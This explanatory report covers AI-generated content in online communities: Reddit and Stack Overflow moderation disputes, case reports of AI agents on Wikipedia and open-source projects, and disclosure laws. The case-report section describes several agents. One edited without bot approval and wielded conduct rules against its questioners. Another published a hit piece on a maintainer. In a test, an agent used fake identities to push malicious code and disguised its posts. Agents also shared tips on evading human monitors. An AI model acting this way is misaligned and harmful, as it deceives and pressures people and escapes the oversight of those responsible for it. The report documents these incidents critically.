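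Votes do not reliably separate AI comments from human ones either. The researchers compared scores in 102 cases, each covering one subreddit in one month, and found no consistent difference in 76. AI comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26, most often in a subreddit for relationship advice. Human comments scored higher only in r/worldnews in June 2023. The comparison did not control for topic or for how well known the author was, and AI comments were also longer, which may have raised their scores. Even so, members were clearly not routinely voting AI text down.

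### What fifteen moderators said

Moderators have to look for AI text or rely on reports, because tone and votes won't bring most of it to their attention. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed fifteen volunteer moderators in the summer of 2023 for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*. Together, the fifteen moderated over 100 subreddits, the largest with more than 32 million members. The researchers recruited from communities that restricted AI content, so the group was more worried about it than most moderators.

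Twelve of the moderators looked for patterns in the writing. Six considered the account's past behaviour, four noticed writing that was unusual for their community, and four used expert knowledge to catch errors. The researchers left the specific signs out of the paper to avoid helping people evade detection. Six moderators also pasted posts into detection software, though they did not trust it much. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a fiction-writing community, had tried a tool that flagged every poem.

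Checking suspected AI text is slow. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where members expect detailed answers from people who know the subject, explained that posting AI text takes a moment but assessing it means reading all of it. Moderators had to read closely because AI answers there imitated scholarly ones, sometimes with invented citations. Communities of this kind had also faced automated attacks. The r/AskHistorians moderators once had to ask Reddit's staff to stop a wave of accounts posting ChatGPT text, because staff had tools that the volunteer moderators lacked.

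The moderators were careful about accusing anyone. One from r/explainlikeimfive, where members ask for simple explanations, did not want to ban people wrongly for using ChatGPT and said the team might watch an account for a while first. A moderator of r/changemyview described several layers of checking and said, "We always try to talk to the user." Talking to the user suits cases where a person has relied too heavily on a chatbot better than cases where the user is an AI agent.

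Seven of the fifteen moderators depended on members to help find AI content, and a moderator of r/news called users "the first line of defense". But a moderator of a political subreddit said that the mere possibility of AI led members to accuse each other, and classed this as incivility. On r/Zelda, a forum for fans of the video games, whole comment sections filled with attacks on people who had used AI and on people who objected to it. These moderators wanted members to tell them about suspected AI content outside the thread.

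Nobody knows how accurate these moderators were. Lloyd and colleagues found that most trusted their own methods and seemed unaware that they might be biased, for example against non-native speakers or newcomers. Moderators have little chance to discover their mistakes, because a wrongly accused member may simply leave, and nobody complains about an AI comment that nobody suspects. The r/news moderator did recognise the second problem, and the paper takes its title from their remark that there had to be a lot that the team was missing.

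The researchers recorded low concern for both of the r/changemyview moderators they interviewed. One was somewhat worried that AI would make trolling easier but expected the team to cope, since trolls there were not hard to spot. The Zurich accounts arrived the following year and did not behave like trolls. The moderators were describing the problem they had at the time, so this does not reflect badly on them, but it shows that a team can be good at catching one kind of abuse and have little idea how much of another it is missing.

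### Rules about AI across Reddit

Seven of the moderators believed AI content had declined after their communities adopted rules against it, but nobody had checked whether it had. The r/explainlikeimfive moderator thought rules might deter ordinary users but pointed out that bots do not read them.

Rules about AI were still rare on Reddit in late 2024. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) collected the published rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024, and used a language model, checked against human coders, to find those about AI. The share of subreddits with an AI rule rose from 0.6 to 1.2 percent overall, and from 8.4 to 17.1 percent among the largest 1 percent.

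Of the 4,458 rules the researchers analysed, 55 percent banned AI content outright, 24 percent banned it with exceptions, and 18 percent required people to disclose it. Nearly half of the rules concerned images. Communities about art and celebrities were much more likely than others to have an AI rule, and communities for social support were less likely. The researchers excluded rules that only banned bots, some of which would apply to an AI agent.

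In a community that bans AI text, telling someone "this reads like ChatGPT" accuses them of breaking the rules and could lead to their removal, while in a community that allows it, the comment is only about style. False accusations therefore do the most damage in the communities that most want to keep AI out, and members there have the greatest need for a private way to report suspicions.

The low rate among support communities is harder to interpret, because it could mean that AI rarely appears there or that nobody has thought to write a rule. *Machines in the Crowd?* found very little AI text in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth but more in subreddits for motivation and everyday advice, which it also classed as support. Lloyd and colleagues caution against assuming that communities without a rule are unconcerned, because their members care a great deal about hearing from others who have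 been through the same thing.

### Stack Exchange tells its moderators to stop

The company that runs Stack Exchange once went further than any of these communities to prevent false accusations. Volunteers moderate the network's sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT was released, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The site's policy, as quoted in *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023), let moderators suspend people for up to 30 days, without warning, for pasting in such text.

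On 29 May 2023 the company reversed course in a private notice to moderators and published a shorter version the next day. The public version asked moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone for AI use, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023).

The private text, which Stack Exchange (2023) released two months later, was even stricter. Moderators could accept only a "freely given" admission by the author as evidence. They could not rely on detectors, intuition, the timing of someone's answers or similarities between them, and they could not ask a user to confess. An obvious leftover from ChatGPT in an answer, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators also had to decline members' reports that rested on detectors or intuition. They could still suspend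 people for repeatedly posting poor answers, provided they gave quality as the reason and did not mention AI.

In effect, the company had extended an accusation ban to the moderators. Members could still report a suspicion, but hardly any suspicion would meet the standard. The standard might catch a careless person who pasted in a chatbot's answer unread, but it would not have caught an AI agent that wrote competent answers and admitted nothing. Judging answers by quality would have helped only where someone noticed the errors, and AI answers often look right to people who do not already know the subject.

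### The company's evidence

The company had serious reasons. When it ran detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release, they labelled 32 percent as AI-written, give or take six points. Flagging any post that either of two detectors labelled as AI-written would wrongly flag about half of human posts, and requiring both to agree would still wrongly flag about 12 percent.

The notice also said that half of the posts flagged by either detector could be human, which confuses a detector's false-alarm rate (the share of human posts it flags) with the share of its flags that are wrong. The company later estimated that ChatGPT wrote about 2.5 percent of Stack Overflow answers in early 2023. At that rate, 1,000 answers would include 25 from ChatGPT and 975 from people. A detector that caught all 25 and wrongly flagged 32 percent of the rest would produce 337 flags, of which only 7 percent would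 be correct. Moderators who ran a detector on every answer would therefore have had a much higher share of wrong flags than the company said.

In June the company published *GPT on the platform*, in which Philippe reported a test of one detector on 500 answers written before ChatGPT. The detector wrongly flagged 18 percent of them at its normal setting and about 8 percent at a stricter one. The company wanted a rate below 2 percent before it would consider using any detector, and it calculated that even a 2 percent rate would have meant about 150 wrongful suspensions on Stack Overflow in six months. The best detectors now do far better on long text, so these numbers are a poor guide to current software.

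The detectors' error rates may not have been a good guide to the moderators' accuracy either. The Stack Overflow moderator user162327 wrote that the team had never used detectors as a primary reason for removing anything, and that most or all of its members gave them no weight. By this account, the tools had been "plainly obvious" failures within about two weeks. If so, the error rates described software that the moderators had already rejected, and the moderators' own judgement remained untested.

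The company's other argument did concern the moderators' decisions. Before the ban, 0.4 percent of people who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within three weeks, compared with 6.6 percent after it. The number of these frequent answerers had fallen by 42 percent since ChatGPT's release, and the company suspected that wrongful suspensions were part of the reason.

To show that many of the suspensions were wrongful, the company estimated the amount of AI text from the number of drafts its software saved while people wrote. By this measure, ChatGPT answers had fallen from about 700 a week early in the year to between 70 and 100. But if 6.6 percent of frequent answerers had each been posting three AI answers a week, there should have been at least 330.

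That calculation assumes that everyone the moderators suspended had posted three AI answers, but the policy allowed a suspension for the first one. At three answers each, a total of 330 means 110 people were suspended. If only one of each person's answers was AI-generated, the total would have been 110 a week, which is close to the company's estimate. The company also says that early on it checked the draft measure partly against the volume of moderators' actions, so the measure was not fully independent of the decisions it was meant to test.

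The user ꓢPArcheon objected more broadly that the draft measure couldn't show that the moderators were wrong, because it ignored too many other influences on how people post. As a better test, the user proposed that the company take a suspension it believed to be mistaken, publish the post without the author's name, and have both sides explain their verdicts.

The private notice also raised the possibility of national bias. People in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would predict. The ratio was 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States, so a participant in Pakistan was six times as likely to be suspended as an American. The company blamed detectors that mistake non-native English for AI text. One reader replied that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. Either explanation could account for part of the gap, and the figures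 don't show how much each contributed. The gap was still a good reason to examine the decisions.

Philippe conceded that the company could not produce a list of proven mistakes, because that would require a reliable way to tell who had written each post. The moderators' side had no measured error rate either. In a comment preserved in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), a user called NotTheDr01ds wrote that some people felt they could identify unedited ChatGPT text "at a very high rate". They may well have been right, but their confidence is weak evidence, because the readers who were guessing in Russell and colleagues' study were almost as confident as the skilled ones.

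### The strike and the settlement

On 5 June 2023, moderators and other volunteers went on strike. In an open letter, they argued that the company had all but prohibited them from removing AI content, that false information and plagiarism would spread as a result, and that the public had seen a milder policy than the one moderators had to follow. The work that stopped included a volunteer-run system for catching spam.

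The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. A few days later, Stack Exchange announced an interim policy that let moderators act against AI content again if they had one strong sign of it or several weaker ones. Moderators did not have to file their reasons each time, but had to be able to give them if staff asked. In the announcement, Philippe called the earlier policy "obviously flawed" and apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism.

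The agreement also addressed the company's worry about wrongful suspensions. Moderators would warn people first and suspend them only if they continued, so a mistaken first accusation would do much less harm to an innocent member. People who pasted text into the answer box would see a notice about the ban, because many of those already suspended had not known about it. The company also agreed to test how well moderators could recognise AI text, which neither side had measured.

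The new arrangement also changed appeals, because staff would now ask moderators to explain their decisions. Philippe had written that staff often could not verify suspensions for AI use, although they could nearly always verify other kinds. The negotiators discovered that one likely reason was internal guidance telling staff almost never to ask a moderator to explain a decision. Moderators, meanwhile, had been sending unhappy users to staff in the belief that staff would ask.

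The company kept the list of accepted signs secret at the moderators' request, so that people could not use it to avoid detection. One reader complained that this left everyone else with "a secret and empty policy". Others answered that the site already kept its methods for catching vote fraud private, and that members could report a suspicious post without knowing the list. Suspended members cannot see the list either, and have to trust staff to check that the moderator applied it correctly.

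## Case reports: AI agents found on Wikipedia and in open-source projects

In the Stack Overflow dispute, the moderators and the company usually could not prove who had written an answer. A few cases from 2026 are clearer, because the agent admitted it was an AI or its operator later came forward. In one, the agent cited the community's conduct rules against the people who questioned it.

### TomWikiAssist and the first warning

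In the first week of March 2026, a new Wikipedia account called TomWikiAssist began editing pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also wrote articles, including ones on Constitutional AI (a method of training language models), Scalable Oversight (research on supervising very capable AI) and Long Bets (a site for public wagers about the distant future). *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, describes the Long Bets page as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one. Volunteers accepted some of the account's changes at first, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

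Wikipedia's patrollers, volunteers who review every new article, recognised the writing as AI-generated. On 6 March one of them, SecretSpectre, left a standard first-level warning on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other messages. The warning said that an edit looked like chatbot output and might contain invented references.

Posting such a message on r/changemyview would probably have broken Rule 3. Wikipedia's version is milder than most accusations because it has fixed wording, is about an edit and leaves the recipient room to explain. It might still hurt an innocent newcomer, but less than an improvised accusation in the middle of an argument would.

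The account soon admitted that it was an AI agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and added a statement to its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of its work. In *Being Flagged*, a post on the agent's blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) conceded that it should have said from the start that it was an AI. It also noted that SecretSpectre had not checked the references before leaving the warning, but accepted this as a sensible way to handle a large volume of edits.

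So the account was an undisclosed AI participant for about a week at most. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the agent later wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but this doesn't fit other reports of when it started.

An administrator, Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. English Wikipedia requires formal approval for bots, and the agent had not applied. It later said it disliked how slow the process was, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The lack of approval was enough to justify the block, whether or not the articles were bad or anybody had meant harm.

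### The agent's complaint

Blocked editors can usually still write on their own talk pages, which lets them appeal. Less than a week after the block, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page what the account had been for. The agent recalled in *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) that Lebleu also asked whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. It answered that he had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles itself, and that he had not reviewed its edits before they appeared. It also gave his name, but declined when another editor asked for his profiles on other websites.

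That editor also tried a technical measure intended to halt the software. A similar attempt had seemed to work before the block, but this one did not. The agent then opened a new section on its talk page about the editor's conduct and cited three Wikipedia rules:

- Under the civility rule, it objected that the editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for robots.
- Under the harassment rule, it described the technical measure as interference with a contributor's ability to take part in a discussion.
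- Under the rule against personal attacks, it argued that asking who its operator was amounted to an attack on a private individual.

The blocked agent could not take the complaint to the noticeboard where administrators handle such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider doing so. Instead, an administrator removed its access to the talk page. In its blog post about the affair, the agent called the original block "Fair" and described the questioning at length, but it left out the complaint, as The Wikipedian noticed.

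The three charges differ in merit. People have some reason to avoid insulting even software, because other people read the page and the next account they insult may belong to a person. The harassment charge assumed that the agent was entitled to take part, which an unapproved bot is not. The point about the operator is the strongest, because he was a real person whom the privacy rules could protect.

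The agent made its accusations several days after it was blocked, so they did not delay the block. It could still make them because a blocked account is allowed, as a courtesy, to keep using its talk page. This led to some unpleasant discussion for the editors but did not let the agent make any more edits to articles.

The editors could easily reject the complaint because the agent had already admitted what it was. If it had told SecretSpectre that it was a person with a formal writing style, the same complaint about insults and intrusive questions could plausibly have come from an honest newcomer, and the editors' evidence would have been mostly their impression of its prose. Editors who kept calling it an AI might have been the ones breaking the rule against personal attacks. An administrator would have had good reason to hesitate.

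Lebleu seems to have seen the case similarly. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports Lebleu's comment that editors were lucky this agent worked openly, because others have an interest in hiding what they are to avoid a ban. The case shows that civility rules did not protect an agent that had admitted what it was, but it does not test how those rules would work for one that denied it.

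### Asking who runs an account

Editors had practical reasons for wanting to know who was responsible. A block stops an account, but only the operator can switch off the software behind it or keep it from returning under another name.

The agent's operator was Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial-modelling company. In 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, he said that Wikipedia was missing important material and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He had asked it to contribute to articles it found interesting. After the first few, he let it work alone and stopped following it closely. He found some of its articles quite strange. So for at least part of the time, editors who left messages for the agent could not count on a responsible person seeing them.

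Jacobs called the editors' response an "overreaction". He could accept that they wanted to block the agent, but he objected to the technical measures and to their attempts to identify him. He expected such agents to become common and thought moderators would need more constructive ways to deal with them.

Wikipedia's rule against outing forbids editors to publish each other's real identities unless the person has already disclosed theirs on the site. The rule protects people from harassment and, in some countries, from arrest. It assumes that an account reveals only what its owner chose to reveal. According to The Wikipedian, TomWikiAssist published its operator's full name without being asked, and it was unclear whether this counted as his own disclosure. The editors also couldn't be sure that the name was correct. A language model can invent a name or give the wrong one, and editors who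 acted on it might have pursued a stranger.

Asking was still necessary, because an agent's description of its own independence is poor evidence of who decided what. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia, so the indignant blog posts may not have been its own idea. The editor whom the agent accused also found signs in public code records that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts to halt it. If so, a human was paying some attention while the agent presented itself as making the choices.

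The conflict is less severe than it looks, because editors rarely need the operator's legal name. On Wikipedia, a person who runs an approved bot is accountable for it under a username, which can be a pseudonym. Editors can therefore ask which account is responsible without asking who the person is. This works only if the operator cooperates, and TomWikiAssist's operator had not applied for approval.

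### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent to administrators. The account, HermeneuticMind, was adding AI-generated text to articles on many subjects, hiding where it was connecting from and ignoring warnings. It stopped editing without explanation, and an administrator blocked it.

The account HermeneuticMind cited no rule in its defence, and staying silent helped it only briefly. Ignoring repeated warnings is misconduct whoever does it, so editors did not have to establish whether the account was an AI agent or a person pasting in a chatbot's text. Nobody has confirmed which it was.

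Some editors also wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke on them. One replied that there was "no meaningful difference" in how they should respond to an agent and to a human pretending to be one. That advice is sensible when an account has plainly broken a conduct rule, but it doesn't help with an account that has broken none.

The editor was writing in a discussion about AI agents that began in mid-February and had drawn more than 140 comments from over 36 people. Some participants thought that Wikipedia's rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others answered that a rule aimed at fast, repetitive editing may not catch an agent that edits at a human pace and volume. Lebleu had the opposite worry, and said in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) that an agent can run "24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption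 than a human editor. Both concerns are reasonable, but editors can at least notice unusual speed. Later in March the community adopted a stricter rule against AI-generated text, whoever submits it.

### A newcomer's task in matplotlib

Open-source software projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes, called pull requests. They depend on contributions from strangers, so the volunteers who maintain them are expected to be welcoming. Many projects label easy tasks "good first issue" for beginners. Maintainers often spend longer reviewing a beginner's pull request than they would have spent making the change themselves, but they accept this because some beginners stay and become useful.

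In February 2026, an account using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The change was a small speed improvement that the project had listed as a task for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. PC Gamer reported that the task was open only to human contributors.

The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. In its comment on the request, which Willison (2026) preserved, it accused him of gatekeeping and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder." It later published an apology but continued to submit code to other projects and blog about the results.

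The agent was appealing to the principle that a contribution should be judged on its content, which many programmers hold and opponents of Hacker News's AI ban also rely on. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh explained why he thought the principle did not apply. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also spent longer finding the improvement, measuring it and writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change. He did so to give a person the chance to learn, and an agent that moves on afterwards does not benefit from that chance.

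The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth including. One reader objected that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on those grounds without mentioning the contributor's identity. Another answered that a human beginner would at least have learned something from the rejection. The objection has some merit, since a technical reason is harder to portray as prejudice. But the maintainers reached their technical conclusion only after further discussion, and their rule was meant to spare them the work of testing each submission before rejecting it.

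The welcome for beginners gave the agent a chance to contribute but did not delay the maintainers, who had a rule to apply and little doubt that they were dealing with an AI agent. According to a reader's comment on Shambaugh's post, Shambaugh had cited an acknowledgment on the account's own website that Rathbun was not a real person. This was much better evidence than writing style and made a false accusation unlikely.

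Most of the harm came after the rejection. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked to its post and not to his account or the full discussion. This is only his impression of comments about himself, but readers who saw only an accusation of unfairness would plausibly read it charitably. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed several AI-fabricated quotations to Shambaugh, and later withdrew it. He was writing under his real name and had a reputation to lose, while nobody knew who was running the agent.

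The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to a copy of his later post on Longterm Wiki, the operator said the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, but did not explain why the agent had stayed online for six days after publishing the attack. It is also uncertain how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. Willison thought an agent could plausibly have done it alone, but pointed out that a person could easily have prompted it. This made little difference to a maintainer, who in either case had nobody to complain to until the operator chose to write.

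### Pressure on maintainers: XZ Utils

People were exploiting the courtesy of open-source maintainers before AI agents could. The best-known example involves XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools that come with many versions of Linux. For years, one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches.

In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that it was moving too slowly, and urged Collin to appoint another maintainer. He replied that he had health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. The complaints continued, and by early 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. In February 2024 a release under that name contained a hidden back door, which could have given an attacker control of a large number of servers. The accounts that had complained had almost no other presence online,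 and investigators later suspected that they were part of the same operation.

Gratitude to a helpful contributor and a maintainer's sense of duty to impatient users delayed a response for about two years, far longer than in any of the cases involving agents. Collin had good reason to trust Jia Tan, who had done real work for a long time, normally the best evidence of good faith that a project can get. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, ended the operation in March 2024 when he noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long and looked for the cause. The back door had not yet reached most of the stable versions of Linux that companies run.

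As far as anyone knows, the people behind Jia Tan did all this without AI. Somebody had to maintain a persona for more than two years, and few groups could do that for many projects at once. An AI agent might reduce the work involved, which is why security specialists paid attention to a test that went wrong in July 2026.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In the test that led to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave models open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to find out what they could do in a cyberattack. The models made 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. In 19 of these attempts, agents took action on the live internet that the testers had not approved, according to figures from AISI's technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

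In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The Decoder reports that after someone raised doubts about the code in public, the agent altered what it had previously posted so that it would seem innocent, and weighed coming back under another name.

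The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. tbreak reports that GitHub, which hosts the project, disabled the fake accounts. AISI learned of the incident separately, when its general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The agent exploited much the same courtesy as the people behind the XZ Utils attack: a maintainer's willingness to listen when several users seem to want something. A specialist at the security firm Veracode told Cyber Daily that the agent's actions closely resembled the campaigns developers already face, but with more speed, persistence and scale. A maintainer who assumes that each apparent supporter is an honest stranger will mistake one operator's accounts for several people.

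The pressure does not seem to have worked this time. The maintainer only had to read the code, not discover that an AI was behind the pressure. Comments on a discussion forum can seldom be checked as decisively. The agent also tried to win approval in a day and a half, while Jia Tan had earned trust through years of good work, so the incident is weak evidence about how maintainers would cope with an agent that took longer to build trust.

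The episode is also weak evidence about how often agents behave this way outside a laboratory. Anthropic called the test conditions "not representative of any of our production models", and OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, made a similar point. But AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and said it had not previously seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person. An operator could presumably also instruct an agent to deceive people.

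### The agents nobody caught

Case reports include only agents that somebody caught, and candid agents are easier to catch. Suppose a site has ten agents that admit what they are when asked and 100 that never do. If editors catch nine of the first group and five of the second, nearly two thirds of the 14 agents on record will be candid, compared with one in eleven on the site. The record would look much the same if the site had ten candid agents and only five hidden ones, and editors caught them all, so readers cannot tell from it how many agents remain undetected.

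The same problem affects how quickly communities seem to respond. Editors flagged TomWikiAssist within about a week, but an agent that goes undetected for three years will not appear in a case report until after that. Journalists also choose how much to cover each detected case. TomWikiAssist received worldwide coverage because it complained, while HermeneuticMind did not complain and received a few lines in a newsletter.

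In September 2026, researchers announced that AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. The agents had used it for about two months as a message board to share tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors, according to Fortune (2026). About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so many were barely disguised. The site's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, but the wider public did not learn of the activity until September.

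Volunteers then searched for more sites and kept finding them, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One was a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July, a second article in Fortune (2026) reports.

After these reports, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, investigated its sites and found attempted edits by OpenAI agents that had not gone through the approval process for bots. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, writes that the foundation was concerned by how much effort it took to uncover the activity. Few forums have a security team that could do the same search.

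These agents mostly used wikis to store notes, pass messages or fetch data, rather than to join conversations. On DseWiki they benefited from having hardly any readers, and there is no sign that a good-faith rule made any difference. An agent that takes part in discussions has readers, who may become suspicious, but it leaves less obvious traces than thousands of strange edits.

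## Disclosure requirements in law and on platforms

Wikipedia's editors could deal with TomWikiAssist quickly because the agent disclosed that it was an AI. Disclosure requirements are laws or platform rules that make people state AI authorship or automation. If everyone complied, members would not have to guess whether a person or an AI was writing. Moderators could also act against an undisclosed AI account for the nondisclosure alone. The EU, California and China have disclosure laws in force, but in the EU and California a private person who runs an AI agent on a forum usually has no clear duty to disclose it.

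### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Three of the duties in the EU AI Act's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* could affect a forum:

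- Providers of systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read. This does not apply to standard editing or to changes that leave the meaning much as it was.
- Deployers must disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public "on matters of public interest", unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility.

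Each duty also has an exception for law enforcement. EU legislators delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market. Their providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so all three duties are now fully in force.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) broadly interpret the AI Act's duty to inform people that they are interacting with AI, and list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. An AI agent should disclose that it is artificial and "the person on whose behalf" it acts, and it must disclose its nature if someone asks. A line in the terms of service is not enough. Providers may treat it as obvious that an interaction is with AI only where an average person would have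 almost no doubt, and general awareness that bots exist does not meet that standard. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

These rules often do not bind the person who runs an account, though they would suit a forum well if they did. The duty to inform people falls on the provider, usually a software company. The duty to label published text falls on deployers, but the Act exempts people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity", unless they regularly earn money from it. The Commission's examples of exempt use include a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media, so a hobbyist who posts AI-written comments is almost certainly exempt too. Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.

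Providers and deployers who break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them. A forum member complaining about an account would first have to work out which company's system was behind it.

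The European Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026, which companies that sign it can rely on to show that they comply. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that failing to sign is not itself a breach, although authorities may ask non-signatories for more information. The code covers marking AI output and labelling deepfakes and public-interest text, but not the duty that matters most on a forum, which is to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

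A repeat of the Zurich experiment might fall entirely outside the Act, which excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study that tests whether people can tell an AI speaker from a human. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers researchers who use a commercial model, since its maker developed it for general use. Research ethics and data protection law would apply in either case.

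### California's bot law

California's law took effect on 1 July 2019, long before most people had heard of language models. It applies to automated accounts, called bots, on which a person produces few or none of the posts. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is unlawful to use one to communicate with someone in California only if all of these conditions hold:

- The user intends to mislead the other person about the account being artificial.
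- The purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a commercial sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law's conditions make it narrow and require a prosecutor to prove motives, which forums with accusation bans tell members not to speculate about. The bot law sets no penalty of its own, but prosecutors can use the state's unfair competition law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

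The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed the conditions about motive. Anyone who used a bot "to autonomously communicate" would have had to make sure that it identified itself at first contact, answered truthfully when asked whether it was human, and did not try to mislead people about what it was. The bill would have covered accounts that a reasonable person could take for a human, including those whose posts were mostly generative AI output. Each violation could have cost $1,000.

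An earlier draft placed these duties on the bot. Amendments moved them to the person using the bot, which is more sensible because a court can fine a person. A committee held the bill in August 2025, and it has not become law. The 2018 wording of California's *Business and Professions Code § 17941* still stands.

### China's labelling rules

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require users who publish AI-generated content to declare it and apply the platform's label. The Measures cover text as well as images, audio and video. They contain no exemption for private individuals or for text that a human has checked.

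Platforms must also look for signs of AI content and label what they find. If a file's hidden data identify it as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If there are no such data but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected. Readers learn of the suspicion from a standard notice, so no member has to accuse another in the thread.

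This works less well for comments than for videos, because the hidden data are stored in a file and a comment pasted into a text box has no file. AI services are also allowed to supply output without visible labels if a user asks, provided they explain the user's duties and keep records for at least six months. The platform therefore depends on the user's honesty for most comments.

Chinese regulators do not require platforms to detect AI content, partly to save them money. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) translates an article on the rules by Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China. Yu explains that platforms combine users' declarations with whatever traces of AI generation they can identify. He also writes that practical guidance for AI agents is still to come.

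The Measures refer to other laws for penalties, and the authorities have imposed such penalties. TechNode (2026) reported in February that a campaign against unlabelled AI content had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. In April, regulators punished three platforms for labelling failures, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). By May, the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) put the number of accounts removed at over 98,000.

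These figures show that China enforces the rules, but not that it catches undeclared comments. The violations TechNode lists include fabricated stories and the impersonation of public figures, which would be misconduct with or without a label. Yu reports that the main platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items in about four months. Nobody knows how many AI-written items went undeclared in that time, so the total does not give a compliance rate.

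### One agent under three laws

Suppose a hobbyist subscribes to a commercial AI agent and has it argue about housing policy on a public forum under an ordinary username. The hobbyist isn't paid for this, and the agent reads and answers replies by itself.

In the EU, a company that sells an AI agent must design it to identify itself as an AI. A hobbyist who uses the agent has no duty under Article 50 of the AI Act. If the hobbyist tells the agent to leave out this disclosure, the authorities can ask whether the company designed the agent well enough, but they cannot fine the hobbyist as a deployer.

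The law is less clear for a hobbyist who builds the agent from free components. The personal exemption covers only deployers, and someone who builds a system for their own use might count as its provider. The Commission's examples of self-built systems involve companies and public bodies, so it is hard to predict how an authority would treat an individual.

California's law does not apply, because the agent is neither selling anything nor trying to influence an election. If it argued about a ballot measure on rent control, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the hobbyist meant to deceive people about the content of its comments. On a Chinese platform, the hobbyist would have to declare that the comments were AI-generated.

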